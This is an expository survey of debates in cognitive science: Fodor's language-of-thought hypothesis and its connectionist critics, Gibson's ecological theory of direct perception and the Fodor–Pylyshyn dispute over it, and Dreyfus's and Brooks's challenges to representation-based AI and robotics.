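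In his argument from perception, Fodor noted that sense organs respond to physical properties, such as the frequency and intensity of sound, whereas people make judgments such as "there is a robin on the lawn." He concluded that perceivers must use what they already know to compute descriptions like the one of the robin from descriptions of physical properties. Gibson would deny that perceivers need to infer anything here, and Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn criticized his view at length in 1981.

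The weakness of the whole case is that it depends on no other plausible theory being available, so it holds only until one turns up. Fodor acknowledged this by calling the commitment provisional. Showing that thinking needs a medium also doesn't show that it needs a language. If the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the cup, it computes, but it could do so with quantities such as firing rates and no inner sentences. Considered action and concept learning come closer to requiring sentences, because they involve "or", "not" and things that might happen.

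The argument from concept learning also led Fodor to conclude that people do not learn concepts, even the concept of a carburettor. To test the hypothesis that the rewarded cards show red circles or black squares, a learner must already be able to think of red circles or black squares, so testing hypotheses cannot be how anyone first gets a concept. Fodor called concepts innate, meaning that experience may trigger a concept without giving the learner any evidence for it, not that newborns can already think about carburettors. Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, point out that this position has had few supporters, but add that it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with the argument. Most critics deny that testing hypotheses is the only way to learn a concept. The psychologist Susan Carey, for example, thinks that children build new concepts using analogy and induction.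 Fodor objected that they would already need the new concepts to do this.

### Who reads the inner sentences?

If people learn English by testing hypotheses such as "'chair' applies to chairs", they must frame the hypotheses in some other language, and it seems that they must have learned that one too. Fodor replied that the language of thought is innate, so nobody learns it.

A similar problem arises for understanding. If understanding the sentence "the cup is full" means translating it into an inner sentence, then something must understand the inner sentence as well. Either there is a further language behind that one, and so on without end, or there is a reader inside the head. Fodor's answer was that people think in the language of thought as a computer runs on its machine code, without reading or interpreting it. The machine that added "muk" to its list shows how this is possible. It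 processed "gav > muk" correctly because of how it was built, and needed no second set of strings to explain what ">" meant.

This stops the regress but invites another objection. If people can use inner sentences without translating them, perhaps they can use English without translating it, and the inner language is unnecessary. Laurence and Margolis (1997), in *Regress Arguments against the Language of Thought*, think that Fodor never properly answered this and instead went back to the question of learning, where he could say that English is learned and the inner language is not. They reply that the objection works only if the sole reason to believe in a language of thought is that it explains how people learn, understand and mean things by English. The arguments from action, concept learning and perception are separate reasons. Critics would have to defeat those too, and if they succeeded,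 the regress would add nothing.

### The formality condition

Fodor (1980) also argued, in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, that if thinking is computation, mental processes have access only to the form of representations, not to their truth, meaning or reference. He called this the formality condition. The string machine satisfies it, since it would have added "muk" whether or not the cup was full. A brain that finds the unseen cup by subtraction would satisfy it too.

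Fodor's example was a program by Terry Winograd that discussed a collection of blocks in something close to English and rearranged them on request. The blocks did not exist, but Winograd had set up the computer's memory as it would have been if they did. Fodor described the program as "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". All its beliefs were false, and this did not affect how it ran.

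Fodor defended the formality condition by looking at how people explain behaviour. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother. Someone who knew only that he wanted to marry a certain woman, and that she was his mother, could not predict whether he would court her or flee, because that depends on how he represents her to himself. The representations JOCASTA and MY MOTHER refer to the same woman, so the difference in their effects must come from their form.

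The condition restricts psychology to the form of thoughts, so psychology can study belief but not knowledge, and only part of seeing. Knowing something requires that it be true, and seeing a cup requires that a cup be there. Fodor also described two people, Sam and Misha, who each think "I'm ill". Their thoughts have the same form and lead to the same behaviour, yet one may be true and the other false. He recommended classifying thoughts by form to explain behaviour and by what they are about for other purposes. He agreed that something in the relation between people and the world must connect symbols to things, and later proposed a theory of this connection that enactivists and others have disputed.

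Many philosophers object that Fodor's view seems to leave meaning no role in causing behavior. If someone intends to walk to the grocery store, they go there and not to the post office, apparently because their intention is about the store. On Fodor's view, only the form of the intention causes their legs to move. Ned Block and Tyler Burge, among others, have therefore argued that computations can respond to meaning as well as to form. Fodor spent years trying to show that the formality condition leaves room for meaning to matter, but he persuaded few people.

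### Networks as rivals

In the 1980s connectionism emerged as a rival to Fodor's view. Connectionists build networks of simple units joined by connections of various strengths. Each unit adds up the activity that reaches it and passes some on, and the network learns by changing the strengths of its connections. Marr and Poggio's first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes was a network of this general type, but they set the connections themselves rather than having the network learn them.

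Some people welcomed connectionist networks as a way to do without talk of goals, beliefs and meanings. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this was a misunderstanding, because connectionists also accept that inner states stand for things. They gave the example of a network for the Necker cube, in which each unit stands for a feature of the drawing seen in one way or the other, and the designers' labels on the units record what they represent. The two sides disagree about whether these inner states have parts.

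A classical machine that holds the string "A & B" also holds the string "A", because "A" is a physical part of "A & B". A single rule, "from P & Q, write P", lets the machine infer the first part of any conjunction. In the simplest kind of network, one unit stands for "A and B", another stands for "A", and a connection between them makes the second active whenever the first is. This reproduces the inference, but getting from "C and D" to "C" requires another connection, and the network could have the first connection without the second.

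Fodor and Pylyshyn first argued from productivity. A person can understand indefinitely many sentences, such as "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", and finite means can produce this ability only if the sentences are built from reusable parts. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland doubted that people have such an unlimited ability, citing "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which almost nobody can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that such sentences strain memory and that other nested sentences are easy. But they did not want their case to depend on infinite abilities that nobody ever exercises, so they turned to systematicity.

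Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that nobody can think that John loves the girl and yet be unable to think that the girl loves John. If thoughts are inner sentences, this is because the two thoughts are made of the same parts. Native speakers who can say one can also say the other, whereas someone who learned English from a phrase book could memorise "John loves the girl" without knowing how to say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet, though they offered no experiment to show it, that animals are systematic too, and that any creature that can learn to choose a picture with a square larger than a triangle can also learn to choose one with a triangle larger than a square.

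Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can be systematic. But one can build a network that represents only one of two related thoughts as easily as one that represents both, so the fact that a mind is a network does not explain why every mind is systematic. Connectionists can explain systematicity only by giving their networks representations with parts, and processes that respond to those parts, and then they have only shown how a brain might implement a language of thought.

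The same complaint applies to the classical view, though less forcefully. Fodor and Pylyshyn derived systematicity from a grammar in which "John" and "the girl" belong to the same category and can fill the same positions. A classical machine could have a clumsier grammar, with one set of nouns for those who love and another for those who are loved, and there would then be gaps in what it could represent. The classical theory therefore also needs an assumption about which grammars minds have, which a language of thought alone does not supply.

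### Replies to the dilemma

Paul Smolensky tried to escape the dilemma with representations that have structure but no literal parts. His method assigns a list of numbers to each thing and to each role it can play. Suppose John is (1, 2), the girl is (3, 1), the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of beloved is (1, −1). Multiplying each number for John by each number for the lover gives a grid with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). Doing the same for the girl and the beloved gives (3, −3) and (1, −1). The sum of the two grids, with rows

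(4, −2)

(3, 1),

represents John as loving the girl, and no single number in it stands for John. Yet John is recoverable. Multiply each row by the lover's (1, 1), add the results and halve them, and the rows give (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is John's (1, 2). The grid for the girl loving John is different, with rows (4, 2) and (3, −1), but the same operations produce it.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that parts which are not present cannot do anything, so they cannot explain why thinking follows the structure of thoughts. One answer is a network that David Chalmers trained to turn compressed representations of active sentences into representations of passive ones without unpacking them first. The network's operations responded to the structure of the sentences even though their parts were not physically present. Murat Aydede, a philosopher sympathetic to Fodor, thinks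 that such a network may simply be another way of having a language of thought, since the hypothesis does not require the parts of an inner sentence to be laid out side by side. If Aydede is right, Smolensky succeeded, but his account is a version of Fodor's hypothesis rather than a rival to it.

Others, including Dennett and Kent Johnson, think that Fodor and Pylyshyn exaggerated how systematic thought is. Fodor and Pylyshyn admitted exceptions in language, such as the idiom in "the man kicked the bucket", which knowing the words does not help much with. Terence Horgan and John Tienson add that people depart from the rules of logic more often than one would expect if they thought by following them. These doubts weaken the claim that systematicity is a law of psychology, but the example of John and the girl still holds.

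In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni gave people and a neural network the same test. Volunteers learned from a few examples that some nonsense words stood for coloured circles and others for operations, such as repeating a circle three times. They then interpreted new combinations of the words correctly about four times in five. The network did about as well after training on a long series of small invented languages that gave the same words different meanings. But it failed completely on standard tests that required longer outputs than those it had trained on.

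The experiment shows that a network can acquire systematicity by learning, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had not denied. It also suggests an explanation they had not seriously considered, that minds are systematic because of what they have had to learn. In 2025 Yukang Yang and colleagues examined how a large language model continues simple patterns, such as those in which the third item repeats the first. They found that some parts of the model convert the words into abstract variables, others continue the pattern over those variables, and others look up the word that belongs in the empty place. A follower of Fodor can call this an implementation of symbols, but the model acquired it in training, so its original architecture did not have to contain symbols.

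### The language of thought revived

Some recent defenders of the language of thought have returned to Fodor's 1975 strategy of looking at what successful theories in psychology assume. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, list six properties of a language of thought. Its representations have separate parts, and a part stays the same whatever role it plays. The representations also attach predicates to things, contain logical operators such as "not" and "or", can serve as premises in all sorts of inference, and can have abstract content. Quilty-Dunn and his colleagues argue that these properties turn up together in many areas of the mind, including some that have little to do with language. They allow that the mind also uses images, associations and processes like those of neural networks, so their claim is more modest than the one Fodor is famous for.

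Part of their evidence comes from vision. The visual system keeps a temporary record of each object it tracks, which psychologists call an object file. People can forget an object's colour while remembering its tilt, as one would expect if the file listed each feature separately. The files also hold more than appearances, since people who see a word in a box identify a matching picture faster when it appears in the same box than in a different one.

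Other evidence comes from animals without language. In one task, an experimenter hides treats in two pairs of cups, one treat per pair, and then shows that one cup is empty. The other cup in that pair must hold a treat, while each cup in the other pair has only an even chance. An animal that merely avoided the empty cup would choose among the remaining three at random. A grey parrot that had some training in English labels reliably chose the cup that had to hold a treat, as if reasoning "this one or that one; not this one; so that one". But the parrot may instead have kept track of where the treats might be, and updated the chances, without any symbol for "or" or "not".

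For adults, Quilty-Dunn and his colleagues point to quick, unreflective attitudes toward people and groups. In some experiments, a single statement about a person changes these attitudes, and the effect depends on the relation the statement describes between two things, as well as on its mentioning both. This is hard to explain if the attitudes are associations, as many psychologists had thought, because associations grow stronger the more often two things occur together. Quilty-Dunn and his colleagues also cite statistical models of concept learning, many of the most successful of which treat concepts as expressions in an inner language and learning as a search for the simplest expression that fits the data.

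The journal printed the article with thirty commentaries. Gary Lupyan, in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* (2023), argued that people do not think as the hypothesis predicts with respect to separate parts, stable roles or logical operators. Another objection was that the statistical models, which use symbols, may describe what people learn without describing how they learn it. Few researchers believe that the brain writes down the rules of probability and calculates with them, and most think that it approximates the results in some other way. The objection uses Marr's distinction between a computation and the algorithm that carries it out.

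One critic also doubted that the hypothesis could be shown to be false, because its defenders accept many formats of mental representation, and so a task that people perform without inner sentences does not count against them. Hartshorne and his co-authors agreed that language-like representations are part of the best account of the mind, but thought that researchers could not understand them apart from the neural networks and other processes they work with. In their reply to the commentaries, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum called the language of thought a working hypothesis. The evidence for it has to come one ability at a time, since a parrot's success in a task with four cups is no reason to think that it also needs inner sentences to land on a perch.

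## Gibson: perception without inference

A parrot about to land on a perch has to slow down at the right moment. A classical theorist would expect its brain to represent its speed and its distance from the perch, and to compute from these when to brake. The American psychologist James Gibson thought that the light around the bird contains the information it needs, so it can control its landing without inferring or representing anything. He called this direct perception and defended it in books published in 1966 and 1979. His followers call themselves ecological psychologists because they study animals together with their surroundings.

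### Light, movement and affordances

At any point in a lit room, light arrives from all directions, and it differs from one direction to the next because it comes from different surfaces. Seen from that point, a cup, a desk and a lamp each fill a certain angle, and the desk's angle contains smaller ones for the grain of the wood. Gibson called this arrangement of light the optic array. It exists whether or not an eye is there to sample it.

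The optic array changes in regular ways when the point of observation moves. As someone walks toward a door, everything in view streams outward from the place they are heading for. The flow stops when they stop and reverses when they back away. The light therefore contains information about the walker's own movement as well as about the room.

Gibson used the term "invariants" for properties of the array that stay the same while the rest changes. A cup on a checked tablecloth hides about the same number of squares at its base wherever it stands, although its image shrinks with distance. On level ground, someone whose eyes are 1.6 metres up will see the horizon cut a 3.2-metre pole in half, however far away the pole is. The fraction of the pole below the horizon is therefore information about the pole's height relative to the viewer's eye height.

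Marr began with an image whose brightness could have many causes. Gibson thought such ambiguity comes mostly from treating vision as a series of snapshots. In a single snapshot, a small arrow nearby can look like a large one far off. But if the viewer leans ten centimetres to the side, an arrow one metre away shifts by nearly six degrees, and one ten metres away by about half a degree. In *The ecological approach to visual perception*, Gibson (1979) therefore described vision as the work of a whole system, with eyes in a head on a body that stands on the ground. People read a street sign by moving their eyes along it, tilting their heads to avoid the glare and walking closer if the letters are too small. On this view, exploration is part of seeing and does not just supply input for a later process.

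George Kaplan showed people a random texture and gradually deleted it along a line. The individual frames contained no edge, but when they were shown in motion, observers saw the edge of one sheet with another surface behind it.

Gibson's boldest claim concerns affordances, the actions an object or place makes possible for an animal. Affordances depend on the animal as well as the object, so a cup affords grasping to a person but not to a fly. Certain South African limpets, once they are big enough, attack a small predatory snail but flee from a large starfish, and still larger limpets attack both. In 1984 the psychologist William Warren found something similar in people. He showed tall and short men pictures of stairs and asked which they could climb in the normal way. Both groups judged stairs climbable up to a step height of about 0.88 of their leg length.

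In the chapter *The Theory of Affordances*, Gibson proposed that the layout of surfaces may constitute what they afford, in which case anyone who perceives the surfaces perceives what they are good for. He called the hypothesis radical because it places the meaning of things in the environment, whereas other psychologists had thought that the mind adds it. Warren's result fits the hypothesis because it shows that people see stairs in relation to their own bodies. However, a person who inferred the height of the steps and compared it with a stored leg length would judge the same stairs climbable.

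### Time to contact

The psychologist David Lee worked out the best-known example of how light could control action without any measurement of distance or speed. Suppose a ball 20 centimetres wide is 10 metres away and approaching at 2 metres a second. For small angles, the angular size of its image is its width divided by its distance, or 0.2/10 = 0.02 radians, which is a little over one degree. The image grows at a rate of

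(width × speed)/distance² = (0.2 × 2)/10² = 0.004 radians a second.

Dividing the size by the rate of growth gives 5 seconds, which is when the ball will arrive. Lee called this ratio tau. The ball's width cancels out, leaving distance divided by speed. A ball twice as wide, twice as far away and twice as fast would produce the same size and rate of growth. An eye could not tell the two balls apart by these means, but it would not need to, because both arrive in 5 seconds.

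Tau equals the time to contact only if the object's size and speed stay constant. Gannets, which dive for fish from heights of up to 30 metres, speed up as they fall. A gannet 10 metres above the water and falling at 20 metres a second has a tau of 0.5 seconds but will hit the water in about 0.45. The error is larger early in a dive, because gravity then increases the bird's speed by a larger proportion before impact. So if gannets fold their wings whenever tau reaches a fixed value, they should have less time left before impact after a short dive than after a long one. Lee and Paul Reddish filmed diving gannets and reported this pattern in 1981. The pattern counts against the simpler idea that the birds fold their wings at a fixed height, which would leave them less time after a long, fast dive.

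In 1992 Yong-Chang Wang and Barrie Frost found cells in the pigeon brain that begin to fire at a roughly fixed time before an approaching object would hit the bird, whatever the object's size and speed. Later recordings from the same region revealed other cells that follow how fast the object's image expands, and others that respond most when the object reaches a certain angular size. So pigeons have a signal like tau, but they also have others.

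The evidence about people is weaker. Geert Savelsbergh and colleagues had people catch balls, some of which deflated on the way. A shrinking ball's image grows more slowly, so tau overestimates the time to arrival, and people did close their hands later. But John Wann pointed out in 1996 that the delay was much smaller than if they had relied on tau alone. When Patricia DeLucia showed people computer displays of two approaching objects, they often judged that a large, distant object would arrive before a small, near one that was actually going to arrive first. Tau doesn't depend on size, so people who used only tau would not have made this mistake. They seem to combine tau with other information, such as size and the difference between the two eyes' images. This is some evidence against the idea that perceivers simply pick up whatever property of the light is specific to the time of arrival,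 though a follower of Gibson can reply that computer displays give people less information than a real approaching ball.

### Marr's reply

In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, Marr credited Gibson with asking exactly the right question, how people perceive a constant world through constantly changing sensations, and with perhaps coming nearer than anyone else in the field to a computational theory. But Gibson described the brain as "resonating" to invariants, and Marr thought this word concealed the whole difficulty. Gibson had argued that detecting that a moving object keeps its shape is not as hard as it might appear, since the optic array contains the information. "Rigidity is specified," he wrote, to which Marr responded, "Yes, to be sure, but how?" For Marr, detecting an invariant meant extracting it from the optic array, and he saw no way to understand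 this except as information processing.

Tau is easy to calculate by dividing the size of the ball's image by the rate at which it is growing. But the visual system can't measure that size until it has found the ball's outline, and Marr's colleagues had discovered that the outlines of objects are often missing from an image.

Another psychologist in Gibson's tradition, Sverker Runeson, had offered a kind of answer in 1977. A planimeter is an instrument for measuring areas on a map. The user guides a pointer around the edge of a lake, a small wheel on the instrument's arm partly rolls and partly slides, and the distance it has rolled gives the area. The planimeter doesn't measure lengths and multiply them. Runeson suggested that perceptual systems may likewise register complicated properties without first registering simple ones. The example shows that registering an invariant needn't take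 a long calculation. But a person still has to steer the pointer around the lake, so the planimeter doesn't explain how a perceptual system finds the outline.

Marr's objection is also less damaging to Gibson than Marr supposed. A mechanism that processes light to detect tau need not build a description of the scene. The housefly Marr describes detects expansion and lands without building one.

### The shoe and the Da Vinci

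Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981), in *How direct is visual perception?*, raised a more basic problem. They took Gibson to hold that people perceive a thing by picking up some invariant property of it. All shoes share the property of being a shoe, so one could say that people recognise shoes by picking up that property. The art historian Bernard Berenson was famous for telling by eye whether Leonardo da Vinci had painted a picture, and one could say that he picked up the property of having been painted by Leonardo. Explanations of this kind are always available, so they explain nothing. Fodor and Pylyshyn noted that Chomsky had made the same complaint about Skinner.

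Gibson therefore needed to limit what perceivers can pick up, and Fodor and Pylyshyn considered four limits he might set. One was that animals pick up only "ecological" properties, such as texture, shape and being a shelter, and not properties such as being made of atoms. But Gibson seemed to select the ecological properties by asking which ones animals like us can perceive. People can perceive that something is a shoe, so by that test being a shoe would count as ecological too.

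A better idea was to allow only properties that figure in laws about how things structure light. Even if my grandmother's favourite metal is gold, the laws about gold are not laws about her favourite metal, because they would stay the same if she changed her mind. This limit excludes the property of being a Leonardo. It also seems to exclude affordances. Being edible does not give things a common effect on light, and neither does being something one can write with.

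Gibson sometimes appealed to what people notice. Someone who looks at a landscape sees fields and houses, and needs training to see the patches of colour that a painter would put on canvas. But people don't notice texture gradients either, and these are among Gibson's favourite invariants. Noticing is also a poor guide to how perception works. Eckhard Hess found that pupil size affects how attractive a face looks, even to people who don't notice the pupils.

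Finally, one could say that people directly perceive whatever their perceptual systems respond to. Gibson counted the eyes, head and body as parts of the visual system but gave no rule for what belongs to it. If it includes the brain, it responds to everything people can recognise by sight, so people would directly perceive things like shoes.

### From the light to the room

Fodor and Pylyshyn then proposed their own limit, that the visual system detects only properties of the light reaching the eye. This light and the layout of the room normally occur together, so an experimenter has to separate them to find out which one the visual system responds to. A hologram supplies the light without the object, and people see the object. When someone switches off the lamp, the room stays the same but people see nothing.

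Gibson more or less agreed, but spoke of picking up the information about the room that is in the light. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that by information he meant only a correlation. Light of a certain frequency can affect a cell in the eye, but the fact that this frequency usually comes from red surfaces cannot affect anything. An animal could detect the light without knowing about the correlation, as a bird does when it flies into a window that a person would recognise as glass. They argued that the perceiver has to represent the correlation and use it as a premise to get from the light to the room, which is the inference Gibson wanted to do without.

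Fodor and Pylyshyn added that the light or sound that causes a perception often fits more than one situation. Richard Warren replaced the first "s" in a recording of the word "legislatures" with a cough, and listeners heard the whole word with a cough in the background. A distorted room built by Adelbert Ames looks rectangular through a peephole. Gibson's usual response was that the illusion disappears once the viewer can walk around. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this beside the point, because a theory of perception should also explain what the person at the peephole saw. Moreover, listeners discover that the "s" is missing through an unnatural experience, hearing the tape slowed down.

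Fodor and Pylyshyn's last argument concerns how perception guides action. In their example, a sailor named Smith is lost on a foggy evening when the sky clears and he sees the Pole Star. He can steer for port if he sees it as the Pole Star, but he is still lost if he takes it for a firefly, even though the same light from the same star enters his eyes in both cases. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain the difference by how Smith represents the star, and they found nothing in Gibson's theory that could explain it.

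Fodor and Pylyshyn credited Gibson with recognizing that many earlier theorists had merely assumed that vision starts from points of light at an instant and must use memory to detect any change. A speedometer responds to speed without storing and comparing two positions, and an eye might respond directly to patterns spread over space and time. They also welcomed work by Shimon Ullman, who proved that a few views of enough points on a moving object determine its three-dimensional shape, provided the object is rigid. But they thought Ullman had explained why an inference from light to shape is reliable, and had not shown that vision can do without one.

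### The ecological reply

Michael Turvey, Robert Shaw, Edward Reed and William Mace replied in the same volume of *Cognition*, first disputing what a theory of perception is about. Fodor and Pylyshyn were interested in how people arrive at beliefs, for example that the man on the white horse is the Lone Ranger, whereas Gibson was interested in how animals adjust what they are doing. Someone writing at a desk thinks about the words while using vision to keep head, arm and hand in the right relation to the paper. There are no words for most of this perceiving, and it does not end in a judgement. By calling it direct, Gibson meant that an animal sees the ground in the same way that it runs on it, with no inner object in between.

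Turvey and his co-authors accepted that people also make inferences, but they used the word "perceive" only when a law connects a property of the environment with a property of the light. On this definition, the shoe is not a counterexample, because being a shoe is not an affordance, although a shoe affords wearing, throwing and so on. The Da Vinci is not a counterexample either, because no law connects Leonardo's authorship with the light.

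This commits them to laws about affordances, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had said could not exist. Their main example was the marsh periwinkle, a snail that climbs the nearest plant stem when the tide comes in. They suggested that, where the snail lives, anything upright, opaque and tall enough is climbable, and that such things affect the light in a distinctive way, though they called the details an educated guess. If both connections are lawful, the light specifies that something is climbable. They also borrowed from Dretske the view that laws relate properties, not collections of things. For example, it is a law that diamonds have a refractive index of 2.419. If diamonds were the only things anyone mined from a certain kind of rock, everything mined from that rock would have this index, but that would not be a law. A stem is both climbable and an obstacle, and on the same reasoning the light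 could specify either property separately even if all the climbable things in the marsh were also obstacles.

Gibson's defenders insisted that experiments must settle what light specifies. J. R. Lishman and Lee built a room whose walls and ceiling could move over a fixed floor. When the walls moved forward faster than the person walking inside, the walker reported going backward, as one would expect if the flow of light specifies one's own movement. But Fodor and Pylyshyn could cite the same result for their side, because the walkers perceived the movement that the light indicated and not the one they were making.

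The reply also argued that inferential theories have something to explain. An inference needs premises and hypotheses, and these need concepts, so an inferential theory must explain where a gannet got the premise that it will be hurt if it keeps its wings open. The gannet can't have learned this by trial and error, because birds that make the error die. This is a good argument against learning, but it doesn't rule out evolution. Gannets that folded their wings in time had more descendants, and natural selection could just as easily have favoured a mechanism that represents the danger as one that doesn't.

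Turvey and his colleagues also left a gap in their account. A hungry gannet hits the water head first with its wings folded, while one that wants to rest lands feet first with its wings spread. The two manoeuvres may well start at different values of tau. Something about the bird must determine which value it acts on, and a classical theorist would say this is a representation of what the bird is trying to do. Turvey and his colleagues described the difference as a shift from one set of laws to another, and left it to future science to explain how hunger produces the shift.

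### Where they disagree

In much of the exchange, the two sides were discussing different things. Fodor and Pylyshyn showed that recognising a Leonardo or steering by the Pole Star takes more than picking up a property of the light. Turvey and his co-authors could agree, because they did not count these as perception. The ecological examples, such as landing, climbing and keeping one's balance, hardly involve beliefs, so they do not threaten Fodor's account of belief.

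Fodor and Pylyshyn also had a real disagreement with Gibson over how a perceiver gets from the light to the room. They thought that a correlation can affect a perceiver only if the perceiver represents it. This seems wrong for simple cases. A housefly lands when its view expands quickly because, for its ancestors, rapid expansion nearly always meant that a surface was close. The correlation explains why flies have the mechanism, but nothing in the fly needs to represent the correlation. A built-in response can exploit a correlation without inference. To keep their claim, Fodor and Pylyshyn would have to call the fly's response an inference too, and then the word would no longer imply anything like the premises and conclusions of Fodor's theory of thought.

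But a response like the fly's wouldn't get Smith home. Smith can use the sight of the star to steer, to tell the time of year or to start a conversation, depending on what else he knows, while the fly can only land. The more uses a creature can make of what it sees, the less of its behavior a fixed link between light and movement can explain. People still disagree about how much human behavior can be explained this way, and catching a fly ball is one of the cases they have used to try to settle the question.

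### Bent sticks and buried electrodes

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that Gibson had no account of error. If people "directly perceive" only when they are right, then the theory does not cover someone who takes a poisonous mushroom to be edible. If they can also directly perceive when they are wrong, Gibson has to explain the mistake without appealing to a bad inference.

Turvey and his co-authors answered that perception is never in error. Sharks find flatfish under the sand by the weak electric fields the fish produce. When Adrianus Kalmijn buried electrodes that produced a similar field, sharks dug for them as persistently as they dig for flatfish. Turvey and his co-authors argued that the sharks made no mistake, because such a field goes with food where sharks live and it would be a mistake to ignore it.

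Yet the shark finds no fish. The field presumably produces the same state in it that a real flatfish would, and that state leads to the same digging. Turvey and his colleagues reserve "perceives something edible" for the shark that finds a fish, and say only that something appears edible to the other one. This choice of words leaves open what the two sharks have in common. A defender of representation will say that both are in a state that stands for food, and that in one of them the state is false. The ecological psychologist will say that both are responding to the field, and that all that remains to be explained is why fields and fish usually occur together.

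More recent ecological psychologists take the same view of visual illusions. The philosophers Favela and Chemero recommend giving up the words "veridical" and "illusory", since both suggest a picture in the head that may or may not match the world. A straight stick looks bent in water because water bends light. It will look bent to anyone with healthy human eyes, and the viewer can pull it out and see it straight. Favela and Chemero say a gannet would not see it as bent, because its eyes can accommodate the refraction. Marr had made a similar guess about herons but drew a different conclusion. He thought that human visual processing corrects for many disturbances, such as changes in lighting, but that evolution had not equipped it to correct for refraction.

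Favela and Chemero distinguish illusions from hallucinations, which come from a malfunction in one perceiver and which others cannot share. They explain many laboratory illusions by the unnatural conditions under which people see them, for example with the head held still. This explanation works for the Ames room but not for the Müller-Lyer figure, in which a line with outward-pointing fins looks longer than an equal line with inward-pointing ones. That illusion persists however much the viewer looks around. Turvey and his co-authors had suggested, without testing the idea, that the visual system might measure a line together with whatever is attached to it, so its measurement need not match a ruler's.

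The bent stick is harder to dismiss when refraction affects action. Someone who grabs at a coin on the bottom of a pool will often miss, much as the person in the dark missed the cup that a colleague had moved. A classical theorist takes the miss to show that an inner state misrepresented the coin's position. An ecological psychologist would say that the person's reaching is suited to the way light travels through air, and that they will soon grab the coin if they keep trying.

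## Brooks: robots without a central model

Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972, worked much as classical cognitive science supposes people do. It turned a television picture of a room into a list of facts about blocks and doorways, used those facts to search for a series of actions that would achieve its goal, and then carried them out. Its designers made this easier by painting the walls and blocks plainly. Another early robot, Hans Moravec's Stanford Cart, built a map of obstacles from camera pictures and moved about a metre every ten or fifteen minutes. Outdoors, the shadows shifted while it was computing, so its map was already out of date.

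These robots were brittle as well as slow. Each stage worked only from the previous stage's output, so if the vision program mistook a shadow for a block, the planner would steer the robot around a block that wasn't there. Faster computers would shorten the delay but would not remove a difficulty in the planning itself.

### The frame problem

Suppose a robot's memory holds 100 facts about an office, and the robot can perform 20 actions, each of which changes 5 of the facts. The designer needs 100 statements to describe the changes. But the robot cannot infer by logic alone from "the robot moved the cup to the shelf" that the lamp is still on the desk, so the designer must also state the 95 facts that each action leaves unchanged. This takes another 1,900 statements. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 and called it the frame problem.

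The obvious remedy is a general rule that everything stays as it was unless otherwise specified. Ordinary logic cannot express this rule because a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. By the 1990s logicians had devised systems that could. The designer still has to account for indirect effects, such as a cup moving when the robot moves the tray under it.

Dennett illustrated the wider problem in 1984 with an imaginary robot that must fetch its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, and the robot pulls both out. Its designers then build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot sorts the relevant consequences from the irrelevant ones, and is still listing consequences to ignore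 when its time runs out. Fodor also took the problem seriously, because almost any fact might turn out to matter in everyday reasoning.

### Dreyfus on skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought it was a mistake to start from stored facts at all. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who had described people as absorbed in practical activity before they think about it. A learner driver may follow a rule to change gear at a certain speed. An experienced driver responds to the sound and feel of the engine, and may be unable to say what the speed was. Dreyfus concluded that the expert has stopped using the learner's rules, rather than following them faster. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) describes a related idea that Dreyfus took from Merleau-Ponty, "maximal grip". Someone who cannot quite make out a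 detail leans in until they see it clearly, guided by a bodily sense that something is off rather than by reasoning.

Dreyfus also made a regress argument. A rule is useful only to someone who can tell that the situation calls for it. If recognizing this takes a second rule, the second rule needs a third, and so on. At some point a person must simply respond to the situation. Fodor answered the regress about inner sentences by saying that a machine can work as it does because of how it is built. That answer partly meets Dreyfus's argument, but it does not explain how a machine with a hundred thousand rules finds the one that matters now, which is the frame problem again.

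In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert, a leading AI researcher at MIT, had already attacked Dreyfus's earlier writings. He accused Dreyfus of treating a failure to imagine how an algorithm could do something as a reason to believe that no algorithm could. They also disagreed about chess, and later events favoured Papert, because computers now beat every human player. But computers win by searching through far more positions than a person could consider, so their success is no evidence against Dreyfus's account of how people play.

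### Layers

Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT from the mid-1980s, arrived at a similar view for engineering reasons and denied that Heidegger had inspired it. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), he argued that nobody understood human intelligence well enough to divide it into the right pieces, so researchers who each perfected one piece, such as vision or planning, could not count on the pieces fitting together. He proposed dividing a robot into layers by activity instead. Each layer would connect sensing to action and produce a complete behaviour by itself, and engineers would get a simple layer working in the real world before adding another.

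*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) describes how the lowest layer of Brooks's first robot, Allen, treated everything its sonar detected as pushing the robot away, with a force that fell with the square of the distance. If there is a wall 1 metre to the left and a box 2 metres ahead, then in arbitrary units the wall pushes Allen to the right with a force of 1/1² = 1, and the box pushes it backward with a force of 1/2² = 0.25. Allen adds the two and moves right and slightly backward. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something was directly in its path.

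A wandering layer picks a random direction every ten seconds or so and adds it to the pushes. If it picks straight ahead with a strength of 2, the sum is 1.75 forward and 1 to the right, so Allen moves forward while veering away from the wall. Above this, an exploring layer looks for distant places and replaces the random direction with its own. Since the pushes keep deflecting the robot, the exploring layer tracks where Allen has gone from the turning of its wheels and corrects the heading.

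Brooks called the design the subsumption architecture. A higher layer takes control by sending messages into a lower layer's wire. Each message blocks the wire's usual messages for two ticks of the robot's clock, or about 0.08 seconds in most of the robots, so the lower layer regains control almost at once if the higher layer stops sending. A classical robot does nothing if its planner fails, whereas Allen without its exploring layer would still wander around without hitting things.

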